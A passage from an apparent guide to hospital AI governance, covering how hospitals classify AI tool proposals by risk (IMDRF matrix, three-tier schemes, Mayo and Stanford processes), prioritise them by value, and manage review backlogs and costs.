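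Leaving out the total makes sense. If a low rating is worth one point and a high rating three, an AI tool with 18 low ratings and one high rating averages 1.1, which looks harmless even if the high rating is for the consequences of failure. The drawback is that many AI tools will have at least one high rating. If each modifier had a 5% chance of a high rating, independently of the others, about 62% of proposals would have one or more. Ratings tend to be correlated in practice, so the real share would probably be lower, but a hospital should try CHAI's tool on some past proposals before relying on it to shorten the queue. CHAI describes the tool as a starting point, and its work on the fuller assessment that should follow is still to come.

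### The device regulators' matrix

CHAI's checklist takes its clinical risk levels from a matrix in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The matrix combines the patient's condition with how people use the software's output.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if users normally have time to notice a wrong recommendation, but accuracy is important to avoid unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or timely treatment is important to prevent lasting damage. It is non-serious if accuracy is important but not vital. Non-serious conditions usually progress slowly and need only minor treatment.

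Software counts as treating or diagnosing if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It counts as driving care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by predicting a risk or picking out early signs of disease. It counts as informing care if it sets out options or gathers information without leading to immediate or near-term action.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
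|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. One of IMDRF's examples is software that reads brain images in acute stroke, where doctors must quickly tell a blockage from a bleed before choosing a treatment. Software that plans radiation treatment for a tumour is in category III, software that analyses heart rate to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm is in category II, and software that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I.

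If a product covers several conditions, the highest category applies. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without professional support. A manufacturer that changes a product's intended use should categorise it again.

FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces the matrix, but IMDRF stresses that the matrix is not a regulatory classification. It also has gaps for hospitals. It covers only software with a medical purpose, so it excludes most administrative tools. The category does not depend on whether users can see how the software works, and it depends only indirectly on the software's autonomy.

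The categories also depend on judgement. IMDRF puts software that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus in category III, alongside radiation planning, because the software treats a condition that IMDRF considers serious. Someone who considered tinnitus non-serious would put the software in category II.

### A scheme with three tiers

*Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* (Davis, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme for academic medical centres. The chapter is from *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, a guide by a physician and informatics researcher at the University of Colorado, and offers general advice rather than one hospital's policy.

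| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Administrative and operational tools that don't directly influence clinical decisions | Tools that influence clinical decisions without automating them; research tools using de-identified data | Tools that directly influence high-stakes clinical decisions, use restricted data or count as medical devices |
| Approval | Notice to the AI committee | Full committee evaluation | Risk assessment with sign-off from legal, information security and clinical leaders |
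| Extra information at intake | None | Model card, early equity check, status under federal decision-support rules | The same, plus FDA classification and an early view on whether ethics review applies |
| Scheduled performance review | Not specified | Quarterly | Monthly |

Every proposal also needs a problem statement, a description of the tool and its data, the patients affected, the expected number of decisions and a named champion. A model card is a standard summary of a model's training data, performance in different groups of patients, intended uses and known limits.

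The scheme is short enough for staff to apply in a few minutes, but a hospital that copies it should request the FDA classification on every form. Davis expects staff to consider regulatory status when they assign a tier, yet requesters have to give the classification only in Tier 3. A requester who starts in Tier 2 may never give the information that would move the tool to a higher tier.

The chapter's rule on restricted data also needs to define that term. If it includes ordinary identifiable patient records, nearly every clinical tool goes into Tier 3 and the tiers do little to separate proposals by risk. A hospital could reserve the term for especially sensitive records, such as psychotherapy notes, and leave other privacy questions to the privacy office.

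A tier can also set how many questions a vendor has to answer. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* describes an intake workbook with 57 yes-or-no statements, which CHAI distilled from more than 800 questions in health systems' questionnaires. Sixteen apply to every vendor, and the hospital adds others according to the tier.

### Sorting at Mayo Clinic and UChicago Medicine

Mayo Clinic starts by asking whether the FDA regulates the software. *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) describes the Software as a Medical Device Review Board that Mayo set up in 2022. Mayo already had reviews for research, privacy, security and vendor software, but no one was responsible for tools that its own staff built and put into use. Individual developers hesitated to make regulatory decisions for the whole institution.

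The board uses the FDA's approach to judge how risky a tool is, advises on whether the developers need to notify the FDA, and recommends controls. Most voting members are practising physicians from fields such as cardiology and radiology. Other members have legal, business, research and engineering expertise. Mayo also hired regulatory and quality specialists from the medical device industry, partly to keep the board from becoming a bottleneck.

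Most proposals from Mayo's staff turn out not to be medical devices, and these take a fast track. The developers spend a few hours describing the tool and gathering evidence of quality controls, and regulatory experts then review it in about 30 minutes. The board sees the result without holding a meeting. The developers must still follow Mayo's standards for software and AI.

A tool that may come under the FDA's quality rules gets a full review, which often takes about two weeks and includes at least one board meeting. The board compares the tool with the legal criteria, then the FDA's guidance, then products already on the market. If the answer is still unclear, the board considers a list of "weighing factors", such as whether the intended user has specialist training, whether the output could make a clinician change treatment earlier, and whether the clinician would normally have other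 information to rely on. The board keeps its past decisions as precedents, which should make later reviews faster and more consistent.

The published article reports more than 300 requests to the board and more than 150 reviews, about 15% of them full, but it prints these figures with question marks, as though someone still had to confirm them. If they are roughly right, the board fully reviewed only about two dozen tools. Loufek and colleagues also say that the broader evaluation process has covered thousands of digital health products, but they don't explain how that figure relates to the board's. None of the figures shows whether the fast track let a dangerous tool through.

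Other hospitals could copy the fast track more easily than the legal analysis, which requires expertise that many of them can't afford. The board had no patient members, and Loufek and colleagues wanted more nurses and other health professionals on it. The board followed the FDA's guidance as it stood in 2024, before the agency relaxed parts of it. That change may affect the board's legal conclusions, but it doesn't make a wrong recommendation any less dangerous to patients.

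Dyrda reported that UChicago Medicine sorts every submission before evaluating it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems plan for 'digital equity'*, chief medical information officer Cheng-Kai Kao said that the team checks a tool's accuracy, completeness and effectiveness and assesses its risks even when it solves a real problem. Sorting first saves evaluators' time, but staff then know little beyond what the requester and vendor have told them. A hospital that sorts first should let evaluators raise a proposal's risk tier when they find something new.

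### Four proposals under both schemes

Suppose a hospital receives four proposals: a scribe that drafts clinic notes, a sepsis alarm for the wards, a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments, and an agent that renews prescriptions. The table classifies each one under both schemes, without accounting for the rule on restricted data. The agent appears twice because its classification depends on whether a clinician signs each renewal.

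| Proposal | Regulators' matrix | Three-tier scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe, with notes signed by a doctor | Outside it (II if staff apply it anyway) | Tier 1 or 2 |
| Sepsis alarm | III or IV | Tier 3 |
| Missed-appointment model | Outside it | Tier 1 |
| Agent that prepares renewals for a clinician to sign | I to III, depending on the condition | Tier 2 or 3 |
| Agent that renews prescriptions alone | II to IV, depending on the condition | Tier 3 if the stakes are high, otherwise unclear |

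The schemes agree about the sepsis alarm. It is category III because sepsis is a critical condition and an alarm that picks out early signs drives care. If the hospital's protocol requires nurses to start treatment as soon as it sounds, the alarm moves to category IV because its output leads to immediate action. The same software can fall into either category, so staff can't work out the category from the vendor's brochure.

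The IMDRF matrix and the Davis tiers differ on the scribe. IMDRF wrote the matrix for software with a medical purpose, and drafting notes may not clearly count as a medical purpose. Davis puts "administrative documentation drafting" in Tier 1, but the next doctor may base a treatment decision on a clinical note. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, proposes three tiers, with administrative drafts and internal summaries in the bottom tier and documentation that clinicians have to sign in the middle one. The middle tier seems the better place for a scribe.

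The missed-appointment model is rated low risk in one scheme and does not appear in the other, which is right if the clinic uses it to send extra reminders. A wrong prediction then leads to an unnecessary text message. But some clinics might use the model to double-book appointments that patients are predicted to miss. If those patients do arrive, they may face a longer wait or a rushed visit, and they may well be people who have trouble getting transport or time off work. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) lists eligibility, the allocation of public resources and diagnosis among the areas where AI can have a high impact. On that view, a public hospital should examine double-booking closely.

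The three-tier scheme has a gap for tools that automate low-stakes decisions. Tier 2 covers tools that influence clinical decisions without automating them, and Tier 3 covers high-stakes decisions, so neither describes an agent that renews a hay fever spray without a clinician's approval. In the matrix, this agent would be in category II. If it can also renew blood thinners, the rule on multiple conditions would probably move it to category IV, even if most of its renewals are for sprays.

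A hospital could fill this gap by initially assigning Tier 3 to every tool that acts on care without a person's approval, then letting the committee lower the tier. It could also limit what the proposed tool can do. An agent that can renew only a short list of drugs, and only for patients whose doctor has seen them within the past year, belongs in a lower tier than one without these limits, as long as the software enforces them.

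### When the tier is wrong

Requesters have good reason to make a tool sound safe, because a lower tier means less work and a faster answer. They may also believe that it is safe. A clinic manager who proposes the renewal agent might accurately describe it as a way to clear the inbox but not mention that it handles drugs.

The usual remedy is for staff outside the requesting department to assign the tier. They should ask the requester for facts, such as what happens to a patient if the output is wrong and nobody notices, rather than for an opinion of the risk. They should also write down their reasons. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a proposed protocol for AI in immersive psychotherapy, includes a two-page form with a risk score and a justification for the tier, which a later reviewer can check. But staff may know only what the requester told them, and a written reason can still be wrong.

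Hospitals can also audit a sample of the low tier. Suppose five of 100 Tier 1 tools belong in a higher tier. A random sample of 20 has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five, but on average it will include only one. A hospital can learn from such an audit that its sorting is unreliable, but most of the misplaced tools will stay in Tier 1.

Another mistake is to lower the tier because a person reviews the output. This is reasonable only if the person catches errors. Suppose the renewal agent drafts 200 renewals a day, of which 2% are wrong, and the clinicians who sign them notice half of the mistakes. Two wrong renewals get through each day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. People may miss errors because they have come to trust the software (automation bias), or because they are tired or in a hurry. They can also dismiss the software's output too readily. Davis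 cites research in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of alerts from systems that produced many imprecise ones, so they could easily miss a correct warning.

There is little direct evidence about how well sign-off works in practice. *Large language models in healthcare* requires sign-off for tools in its middle tier, but notes that most of the evidence for those tools comes from simulations.

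Before a hospital lowers a tool's risk tier because clinicians review its output, it can test how well they catch errors. For example, staff could put known errors into a set of practice renewals and measure how many the clinicians find in the time they would normally have. The tier should drop only if the result is good. Such a test will tend to overstate how well clinicians catch errors in routine use, because they know they are being watched and haven't yet spent six months approving drafts that were nearly always right.

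A tool's risk tier can also become wrong when staff put the tool to a new use. In the American Medical Association's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, a clinician describes an AI assessment that she could tell was inaccurate for her patient. Nobody had tested the tool on children or restricted it to adults. Her expertise protected that patient, but a less experienced colleague might have accepted the result.

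IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if they are intended for different contexts of use. Hospitals can likewise assign a tier to each use of a tool rather than to the product. The missed-appointment model would then be in Tier 1 for reminders and would need a new decision before a clinic used it for double-booking. Where possible, the software should block unapproved uses, for instance by hiding an adult score in children's charts. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review of clinical evidence and practice, warns that using a tool outside its authorised purpose, or retraining it locally, may change who is liable and require new validation.

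ONRAMP-AI-VRAR escalates a tool to more formal review if any factor in its score rises by a point or the total crosses 8. A rule like this settles some of the disagreement over when to escalate, but someone has to recalculate the score. New uses often begin informally, so finding them depends mostly on tracking after approval.

### Agents and general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a hospital's internal chatbot, has no single intended use. Staff can ask it to shorten an email or to suggest a diagnosis. IMDRF says that intended-use statements work best when they are specific, and a chatbot that answers anything can't meet that standard. Classifying the model by its riskiest possible use would put it in category IV, so a tool for editing emails would get the same review as software that reads stroke scans. Classifying it by its most common use would overlook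 the dangerous ones.

Hospitals can avoid both results by reviewing the model and its security once, then assigning a risk tier to each use they want to allow. *From Agents to Governance*, an article on the AI skills clinicians need, likewise recommends policies that specify authorised uses and make clear whether clinicians, the institution or the vendor is accountable. For example, a hospital could approve a model for "drafting and summarising text that contains no clinical advice" and require a separate proposal for any diagnostic use.

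Staff will still go beyond a general chatbot's permitted uses, as some did with the secure chatbot at one academic centre. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) reports that people also often turn to public generative tools for mental health support, which those tools are typically not designed to give. A hospital should therefore allow for some clinical use when it assigns a general chatbot to a risk tier, even if its policy forbids that use. Reviewers could read a sample of conversations to see how common this is, but staff would need to know in advance and reviewers would have to protect any patient details.

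Generative models need another check at triage because they can give different answers to the same question. The editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* treats it as a distinct problem when a system changes an important recommendation even though the patient's information hasn't changed, including when the system performs well on average. Staff can check for this with little effort by running a few realistic cases ten times each. If the advice changes in a way that would alter treatment, the tool belongs in a higher risk tier.

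Reviewers can best judge an agent's risk by looking at what the hospital's systems allow it to do. An agent that can only read charts and produce a draft is much easier to contain than one that can change records, send messages or place orders. The proposal should list each permission, who can stop the agent and how quickly they can do so. On ONRAMP-AI-VRAR's form, applicants also describe the boundaries of human control, meaning what the AI cannot do. This approach can miss risks that arise when individually harmless permissions are combined. For example, an agent that can update a medication list and prepare renewals from it could carry its own mistake into a prescription.

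A telephone agent is harder to assign to a risk tier because its calls vary in urgency. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on December 3 that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses, who sort patients' calls by urgency, fell by nearly two-thirds. This saves nurses a lot of time, but it doesn't show whether the callers who needed a nurse reached one soon enough. One caller may want to move an appointment while the next has a fever during chemotherapy, which can be an emergency. A hospital should therefore set the agent's tier by the most urgent call it could receive, even if most calls are routine.

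Risk tiers for agents are also likely to go out of date quickly. PHTI reports that newer AI tools that help measure, diagnose and treat high blood pressure are becoming more autonomous. A product that a hospital adopted to give advice may later be able to adjust doses itself, and that change needs a new decision even if the name and vendor stay the same.

### Uses that hospitals refuse

Neither the regulators' matrix nor the three-tier scheme has a category for uses that a hospital bans, although some hospitals do ban some uses. Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, reported that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems still rule out some uses of AI. The Ontario hospital's block on AI scribes is another example. Hanus and Rude's report from Wisconsin is weaker evidence of such bans, because hospitals there may not have been offered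 an AI tool that acts independently.

A short list of refused uses saves requesters and reviewers time, and it keeps departments from spending months on pilots that leaders would never approve. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, recommends that an AI committee define acceptable uses as part of governance that begins before purchase. The list should name uses rather than technologies. "No AI may tell a patient about a new cancer diagnosis" is clear, while "no chatbots" would also ban a chatbot that only gives parking directions.

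Departments may resubmit a refused use under a new name, so whoever sorts the proposals needs the authority to judge them by what the tool would do. The record of each refused use should include the reason and a review date. Newer models may justify another look if the hospital refused a use because models made too many errors, but better accuracy alone is not a reason to reconsider a use it refused because a person should take responsibility for the decision.

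## Choosing which proposals to pursue first

Staff use a risk tier to decide how closely to examine a proposal, but they must decide separately whether the hospital should spend time on it this year. A safe tool may not be worth the nurses, programmers and money it would need, and a tool that meets an urgent need may be too dangerous to use. Many hospitals put both questions to the same committee, so the answer to one can easily influence the other.

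### Keeping strategy apart from governance

Parker and colleagues argue for keeping governance separate from strategy. They use "strategy" to mean deciding which kinds of tool the hospital should assess and introduce first, given its mission and resources. Executives should set the strategy. Reviewers benefit from having one but shouldn't be responsible for writing or updating it.

One example shows why it helps to have separate groups assess risks and set priorities. Reviewers advise against a tool because of specific risks, executives decide it is a high priority anyway, and the reviewers then work with the developer or the tool's owner to reduce those risks. Everyone involved knows that the executives went against the advice. If one group had weighed the risks and the priority together, it might have convinced itself that the risks were small.

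An organisation's targets can put pressure on its reviewers. According to This Week Health, executives at Jefferson, a health system, have set a target of saving 10 million hours of clinician time over three years. A reviewer who shares responsibility for that target has a reason to judge any tool that promises to save time less strictly.

The case for joining the two is mostly practical. If they were separate, reviewers would waste time on tools that nobody intends to fund. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), chief medical information officer Christopher Sharp says that Stanford's top executives sit on the governance committees themselves rather than delegating the work. He argues that a department can no longer try something just because it looks interesting, because a project outside the larger strategy will fail and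 the money will be lost. In interviews for *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, patients, health system leaders and other stakeholders also wanted tools to match the institution's priorities.

A hospital can get most of the benefits of both combined and separate reviews by having the same people hear a proposal but record separate answers on its safety and its value. A high expected return should never make up for a failure on safety. Reviewers can also start with the part of the value question that takes the least work to answer. At UCI Health, discussions of AI start with what problem the hospital is trying to solve, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If a requester can't name the problem, the reviewers avoid a lot of work.

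### Stanford's three-stage assessment

Stanford Health Care has published the most detailed account of how a hospital can estimate a tool's value before adopting it. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe its assessment of fair, useful and reliable models, or FURM. It has three stages:

1. **What and why.** The team defines the problem and the proposed workflow, estimates how useful the tool would be, projects its finances and looks for ethical problems. The model need not exist yet.
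2. **How.** The team works out how to build or test the model, connect it to the hospital's systems and train staff. It also names the people responsible for the workflow, the budget and the software.
3. **Impact.** The team plans how to test the tool in use, monitor it, and update or retire it.

A coordinator from the data science team runs each assessment, and specialists such as clinicians, financial analysts and ethicists complete the parts that match their expertise. An executive committee reads the first-stage reports at a monthly meeting and recommends which tools should advance. When the assessors recommend against a tool, they discuss with the requesters what changes might alter the recommendation.

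Staff estimate usefulness with APLUS, an open-source simulation program that takes into account that a prediction helps patients only if someone acts on it. Suppose a model flags 30 patients a day, half of whom have the disease, and the only specialist can see four. About two of those four will have it, and flagging more patients won't raise that number. A model with three-quarters of its flagged patients having the disease would raise it to three, while adding a second specialist would raise it to four with the original model. The hospital must then weigh the benefit of treating those patients against the harm of treating people who aren't ill.

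Callahan and colleagues include a sample report on a model that screens for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to amputation. They simulated one workflow in which nurses review the model's predictions and refer patients to a specialist, and another in which the doctor gets an alert during the patient's visit. When the specialist could see only two patients a day, raising the nurses' capacity above about three patients a day added almost no benefit. In the alert workflow, doctors had to read more than about 40% of the alerts before the best model did better than flagging every patient. Below that level, the specialist still had free appointments, so it mattered less which patients the doctors referred.

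The report also values each outcome on a scale where a year of healthy life counts as 1. A year with moderate disease counts as 0.9 with medication and 0.85 without it, so medication adds 0.05. Giving the same medication to someone without the disease lowers the value of a year by the same amount, from 1 to 0.95. The proposed workflow depends heavily on its follow-up test, because medicating every patient the model flagged without further checks would do more good than harm only if over half of them had the disease.

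The simulation probably overstates the tool's benefit slightly, because the team assumed that nurses never overlook a prediction and that the specialist always chooses the best treatment. In the sample report, a deep learning model did best in the simulation, but the second-stage plan oddly specifies a random forest, one of the two models that did less well. Hospitals that use this method should rerun the estimate with the model they intend to deploy.

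### Financial and ethical findings

The financial part projects costs and revenue for the deployment year and the next five years, compared with continuing current practice. The costs cover the software, its maintenance, the staff who act on its output and the care that follows.

Stanford redacted the dollar figures for the arterial disease model but kept the reasons behind them. Much of the revenue would come from operations on newly diagnosed patients. A significant part of the margin would come from testing people the model had flagged by mistake, and the analysts warned that insurers might object. The analysts also expected profit to rise if the model flagged more patients. So a hospital that ranked tools by projected profit alone could favour a model partly because of its false alarms.

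The ethics team looks for effects like this, and for disagreements among the people who build a tool, use it or are subject to it. For the sample report, it interviewed only the project's design leads. The process has since broadened. *Our Process*, from HEAL-AI, the Stanford lab that carries out these assessments, describes interviews with eight to ten people per tool, including patients, and a trained patient panel that reviews the draft report. The lab designed the process to take no more than 30 days. An assessment sometimes helps the hospital turn down a tool whose benefits are too modest to justify the investment, even if its risks are acceptable.

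### Which tools went ahead

Stanford had completed first-stage assessments of six tools when Callahan and colleagues wrote, and two had moved towards implementation.

| Tool | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Sustainable | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from existing CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustainable | No |
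| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Detecting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Sustainable | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

The heart attack tool would have reached too few patients for its cost. The cancer tool needed full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group, though adding other cancers could have changed the result. Favourable estimates did not guarantee that a tool would advance. The calcium tool had not advanced either, although it was projected to be sustainable and had more patients than the arterial disease model.

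Callahan and colleagues say the executives tended to favour tools that were expected to benefit many patients, that were financially sustainable, and whose ethical concerns the hospital could monitor or fix. A tool didn't have to make a profit, but someone had to budget for any outside support it needed.

The number of patients matters because much of the cost is fixed. Callahan and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that integrating one model into a workflow costs over $200,000. That is about $6 per patient for 35,000 patients, but more than $1,300 per patient for 150. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, made the same point to the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that a good model might help only 50 patients.

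The number of patients affected is a poor measure of benefit. Spotting a heart attack sooner may save someone's life. The tool for improving billing codes affects 35,000 patients, but mainly through their bills, and the ethics team warned that it could increase what they pay. Hospitals ranking proposals should multiply the number of patients by the likely benefit to each, even if that benefit is only a rough guess.

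*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* calls FURM well informed but objects that its go or no-go decision includes no specific test of model performance. This outside criticism is fair, although a fixed pass mark would help more at the committee's review than when the hospital is choosing which proposals to examine.

### What Stanford has added since

Callahan and colleagues wrote that every AI system proposed for deployment needed a FURM assessment. According to *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, a wider process, the Responsible AI Life Cycle, determines which proposals need one. Shah gave the transcription of Zoom meetings as an example of a proposal that doesn't. The hospital had already done only the ethical part of the assessment for a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages.

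Stanford has also changed how it finds projects worth building. It launched a secure chatbot for staff in January 2024 and watched what they used it for. This led to ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record, and then to automations, which run a fixed task on many records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital built seven automations in about a year and a half. Tasks that staff already repeat by hand are better evidence of demand than a requester's enthusiasm.

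Small pilots also helped distinguish between proposals that would have looked much alike on an intake form. In a pilot with three ear, nose and throat doctors and 29 patients, clinicians judged two-thirds of the AI summaries usable, but only one-eighth were usable in a pilot of shift summaries for nurses.

To compare projects, Stanford's finance team built a standard tool that estimates cost savings, time savings and new revenue at intake, during implementation and again in use. Three of the estimates show how much depends on what the hospital can price:

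- An automation already in use picks patients who can move to a less intensive unit. It saves about $100,000 in labour, but the team credits it with at least $2.4 million a year in new revenue from the beds it frees.
- One that identifies patients for hospice care would save about 6,570 staff hours a year. The team struggled to put a value on its wider effect, partly because the hospital has no dedicated hospice unit.
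- A proposed one would speed up transfers to Stanford's community hospital, for an estimated $2.3 million to $3.2 million a year.

The last estimate shows why a second person should check the arithmetic. It gives the gain as five beds a day, or 5,220 to 7,330 bed days a year, but five beds provide only 1,825 bed days a year. The team probably meant that the hospital would transfer five patients a day and each would stay three or four days, which would fit the figures.

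Shah and colleagues estimate that Stanford saved $6 million overall in the first year. They value the ChatEHR chat window alone at $2.2 million a year, assuming that 100 people each ask three questions a day, that each question saves ten minutes, and that an hour is worth $120. If each question saved three minutes, the value would be about $660,000. They acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short to use for other work. An estimate like this is good enough to rank proposals roughly, but not to use in a budget.

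Sharp separates "hard" value, which includes revenue, savings, shorter stays and fewer readmissions, from "soft" value. He says Stanford uses AI scribes to help doctors attend to patients better rather than to fit in more visits. Recording soft value separately seems wiser than converting it into dollars that will never be collected.

### Competitive calls for proposals

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has asked staff for ideas through an open call and published them for comment. One entry, *Optimizing New Patient Self-Scheduling Pathways with AI/ML* (2025), proposes software that reads a new patient's medical documents and offers appointments with suitable specialists. The entry form has seven parts: the health problem, how AI might help, how people would find and use the tool, a picture of it, the risks of errors, measures of success, and the team's qualifications.

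The entry makes a strong case that the problem matters. In head and neck cancer, staff took more than four days on average to direct a referral to the right place. The entry also ties the project to one of UCSF's four technology priorities for outpatient care that year. The evidence for the software is weaker than it first looks. The team reports 100% accuracy in identifying cancer and about 90% agreement with physicians on referrals, but one subgroup result is based on 27 thyroid cases. One of the three team leaders is also chief executive of the company that makes the software. The entry discloses this under qualifications, but the form has no separate question on conflicts of interest.

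Open comments help expose such weaknesses. One commenter asked how often patients had seen the wrong provider in testing, whether a person would check the results, and whether the team had tested the software on new cases as well as old ones. The team replied that it had tested it on both and that having a person check the results was essential for safety, especially early on. But under the proposal, the team would consider scaling back human checks after three months, and a committee would want to settle that before the pilot began.

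A call for proposals lets a hospital compare ideas and fund a fixed number, so it never builds a long queue. Stanford's assessors instead take proposals as they come and examine each in much more depth. Calls favour departments with time to write a good entry, and an urgent idea may have to wait for the next round. Calls also can't handle an AI feature that arrives in next month's software update. A hospital could run an annual call for ideas that need development money and use ordinary intake for everything else.

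### When proposals arrive faster than reviews

Thorough assessment limits how many tools a hospital can consider. In 2024 Stanford's team had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month, with two assessments under way at any time. By Little's law, the number of items in progress equals the completion rate times the average time each item takes, so each assessment took about two months.

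Stanford wanted to deploy three to five projects a year. If a third of proposals pass the first stage, as two of the first six did, each tool that completes the process requires five assessments: three at the first stage, one at the second and one at the third. Twelve assessments a year would then produce two or three tools, so to be sure of meeting its goal, the team would have to reject fewer proposals, skip some stages or hire more people.

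A committee can fall behind even if it makes its reviews much shorter. Suppose twelve proposals arrive each month and the committee can review eight. The backlog would grow by four a month and reach 48 after a year. A new proposal would then wait six months for its turn.

Now suppose triage sends half of the proposals to a short review that takes none of the committee's time. The committee then receives six a month, two fewer than it can review, but would still need two years to clear the 48 already waiting. Some proposals will go back to the committee after a short review uncovers a problem, which reduces the benefit.

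| Arrangement | Proposals reaching the committee each month | Change in the queue each month |
|---|---|---|
| Committee reviews everything | 12 | Grows by 4 |
| Half get a short review, none sent back | 6 | Shrinks by 2 |
| Half get a short review, a third of those sent back | 8 | No change |
| Half get a short review, half of those sent back | 9 | Grows by 1 |

Proposals also arrive in bursts, so a committee with just enough capacity for the average workload will still have a queue much of the time.

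A short review still takes a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may miss a hazard that a pharmacist or nurse on the committee would have recognised. With 72 short reviews a year, a 5% error rate would mean approving three or four tools that needed a full review. Faster approval also means more tools to monitor. The hospital should track how often short reviewers refer proposals to the committee, because if they never do, they may not be checking carefully enough.

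Hospitals can also change the order in which they review proposals. Ranking by expected benefit per hour of review would be better than first come, first served, which is easy to defend but gives a tool that could prevent deaths the same priority as one that formats spreadsheets. For example, four small proposals that need ten hours of review each may together do more good than one large proposal that needs 40. Hospitals should still set a maximum wait, because large proposals may otherwise never be reviewed.

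### What review costs in staff and money

Few hospitals publish how much time they spend on review. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, Shah says that auditing two models for reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of labour. That is about three weeks of full-time work for one person, so most of the delay must have come from waiting for data, meetings or people with other jobs. A hospital with the same problem might shorten its reviews more by giving reviewers protected time than by cutting questions from its form.

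AI tools continue to cost money after approval. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) lists the effort and expense of monitoring among the main difficulties for health systems with limited resources. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding to monitor AI comprehensively. Requesters should therefore include several years of monitoring in the first cost estimate. Shah has asked whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised the cost of care by 20%.

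Parker and colleagues found that some governance teams had only one to three people. These teams sometimes concentrated on privacy, law, IT connections and the developer's performance figures. They judged local performance from informal pilots or after the tool went live, so patients may be exposed to a poor tool before anyone has measured its performance.

### Help for hospitals with few experts

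A hospital with few specialists can start by adding AI questions to a process it already has. Cheney (2025) reports in *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* that Yale New Haven Health, though a large academic system, did this by making AI review part of its existing digital health governance. This avoids setting up another committee, but at least one reviewer still has to understand how models fail.

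Free guidance is now easy to find. In October 2026 T-CAIREM, the University of Toronto's centre for AI in medicine, released a governance framework written with input from all 15 members of the city's academic hospital network. It covers tools from first evaluation and purchase to retirement, and includes approval processes and defined responsibilities. The Coalition for Health AI offers its frameworks and playbooks free to any health care organisation, and its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) presents them as suitable for small community health centres. HEAL-AI shares its interview guides, templates and sample reports.

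Free ready-made forms save a hospital from writing its own, but it still needs staff to fill them in. Stanford's simulation software is also free, but the financial projection requires analysts with access to the hospital's accounts. Callahan and colleagues expect other institutions to find it harder to get those analysts' help.

Shared services can supply some of the missing expertise. Parker and colleagues describe a programme in which more experienced health systems advise others one to one, and report that the company Dandelion Health used a grant to test certain AI tools for free. They also heard that governance can't keep depending on volunteers. A regional academic centre could assess a tool once and share its full report with smaller hospitals, which would only need to check how their own patients, equipment and staffing differ.

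Hospitals that buy AI tools jointly still have to do the local work, as a programme in England shows. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* evaluated AI tools that National Health Service hospitals introduced through 12 regional networks. Two networks didn't take part in the evaluation because they felt they lacked the capacity, and one of them was having extensive trouble putting its tools into use.

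A hospital with two reviewers may be safest adopting fewer tools. It can favour tools that similar hospitals have already tested and refuse those it couldn't monitor.

### The cost of waiting

Clinicians often object, with some justification, that slow review keeps useful tools from patients. If a tool would prevent one serious injury a month, a six-month queue would allow six preventable injuries, and the committee's minutes would not record them. Protecting patients from bad tools is not a sufficient defence of slow review, because Stanford's published reasons for holding tools back were mostly about cost and scale. Those reviews saved money and staff time that the hospital could use for other patients, but they are weak evidence that delay prevented injuries.

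Hospitals can shorten the wait without dropping the review. They can turn down weak proposals early, give requesters a date for a decision, and move a tool to the front of the queue when waiting would do the most harm. IHI's *AI Governance* recommends an approach that is "cautious but not paralyzing".

The other objection is that staff who are tired of waiting will use unapproved tools. At Stanford, clinicians were already experimenting with AI tools outside the health record, which created compliance risks, according to Digital Health Insights' *How Stanford Health Care turned generative AI into enterprise infrastructure* (2026). The hospital's secure chatbot gave staff an approved place to experiment while slower projects went through review. Healthcare Innovation gives no figures on whether this reduced their use of public chatbots. Staff had to copy chart text into the secure chatbot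 by hand, which limited its use until ChatEHR brought the same kind of model into the record. Busy people have little reason to switch to an approved tool unless it is nearly as convenient as the unapproved one.

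## Reviewing a proposal and deciding on it

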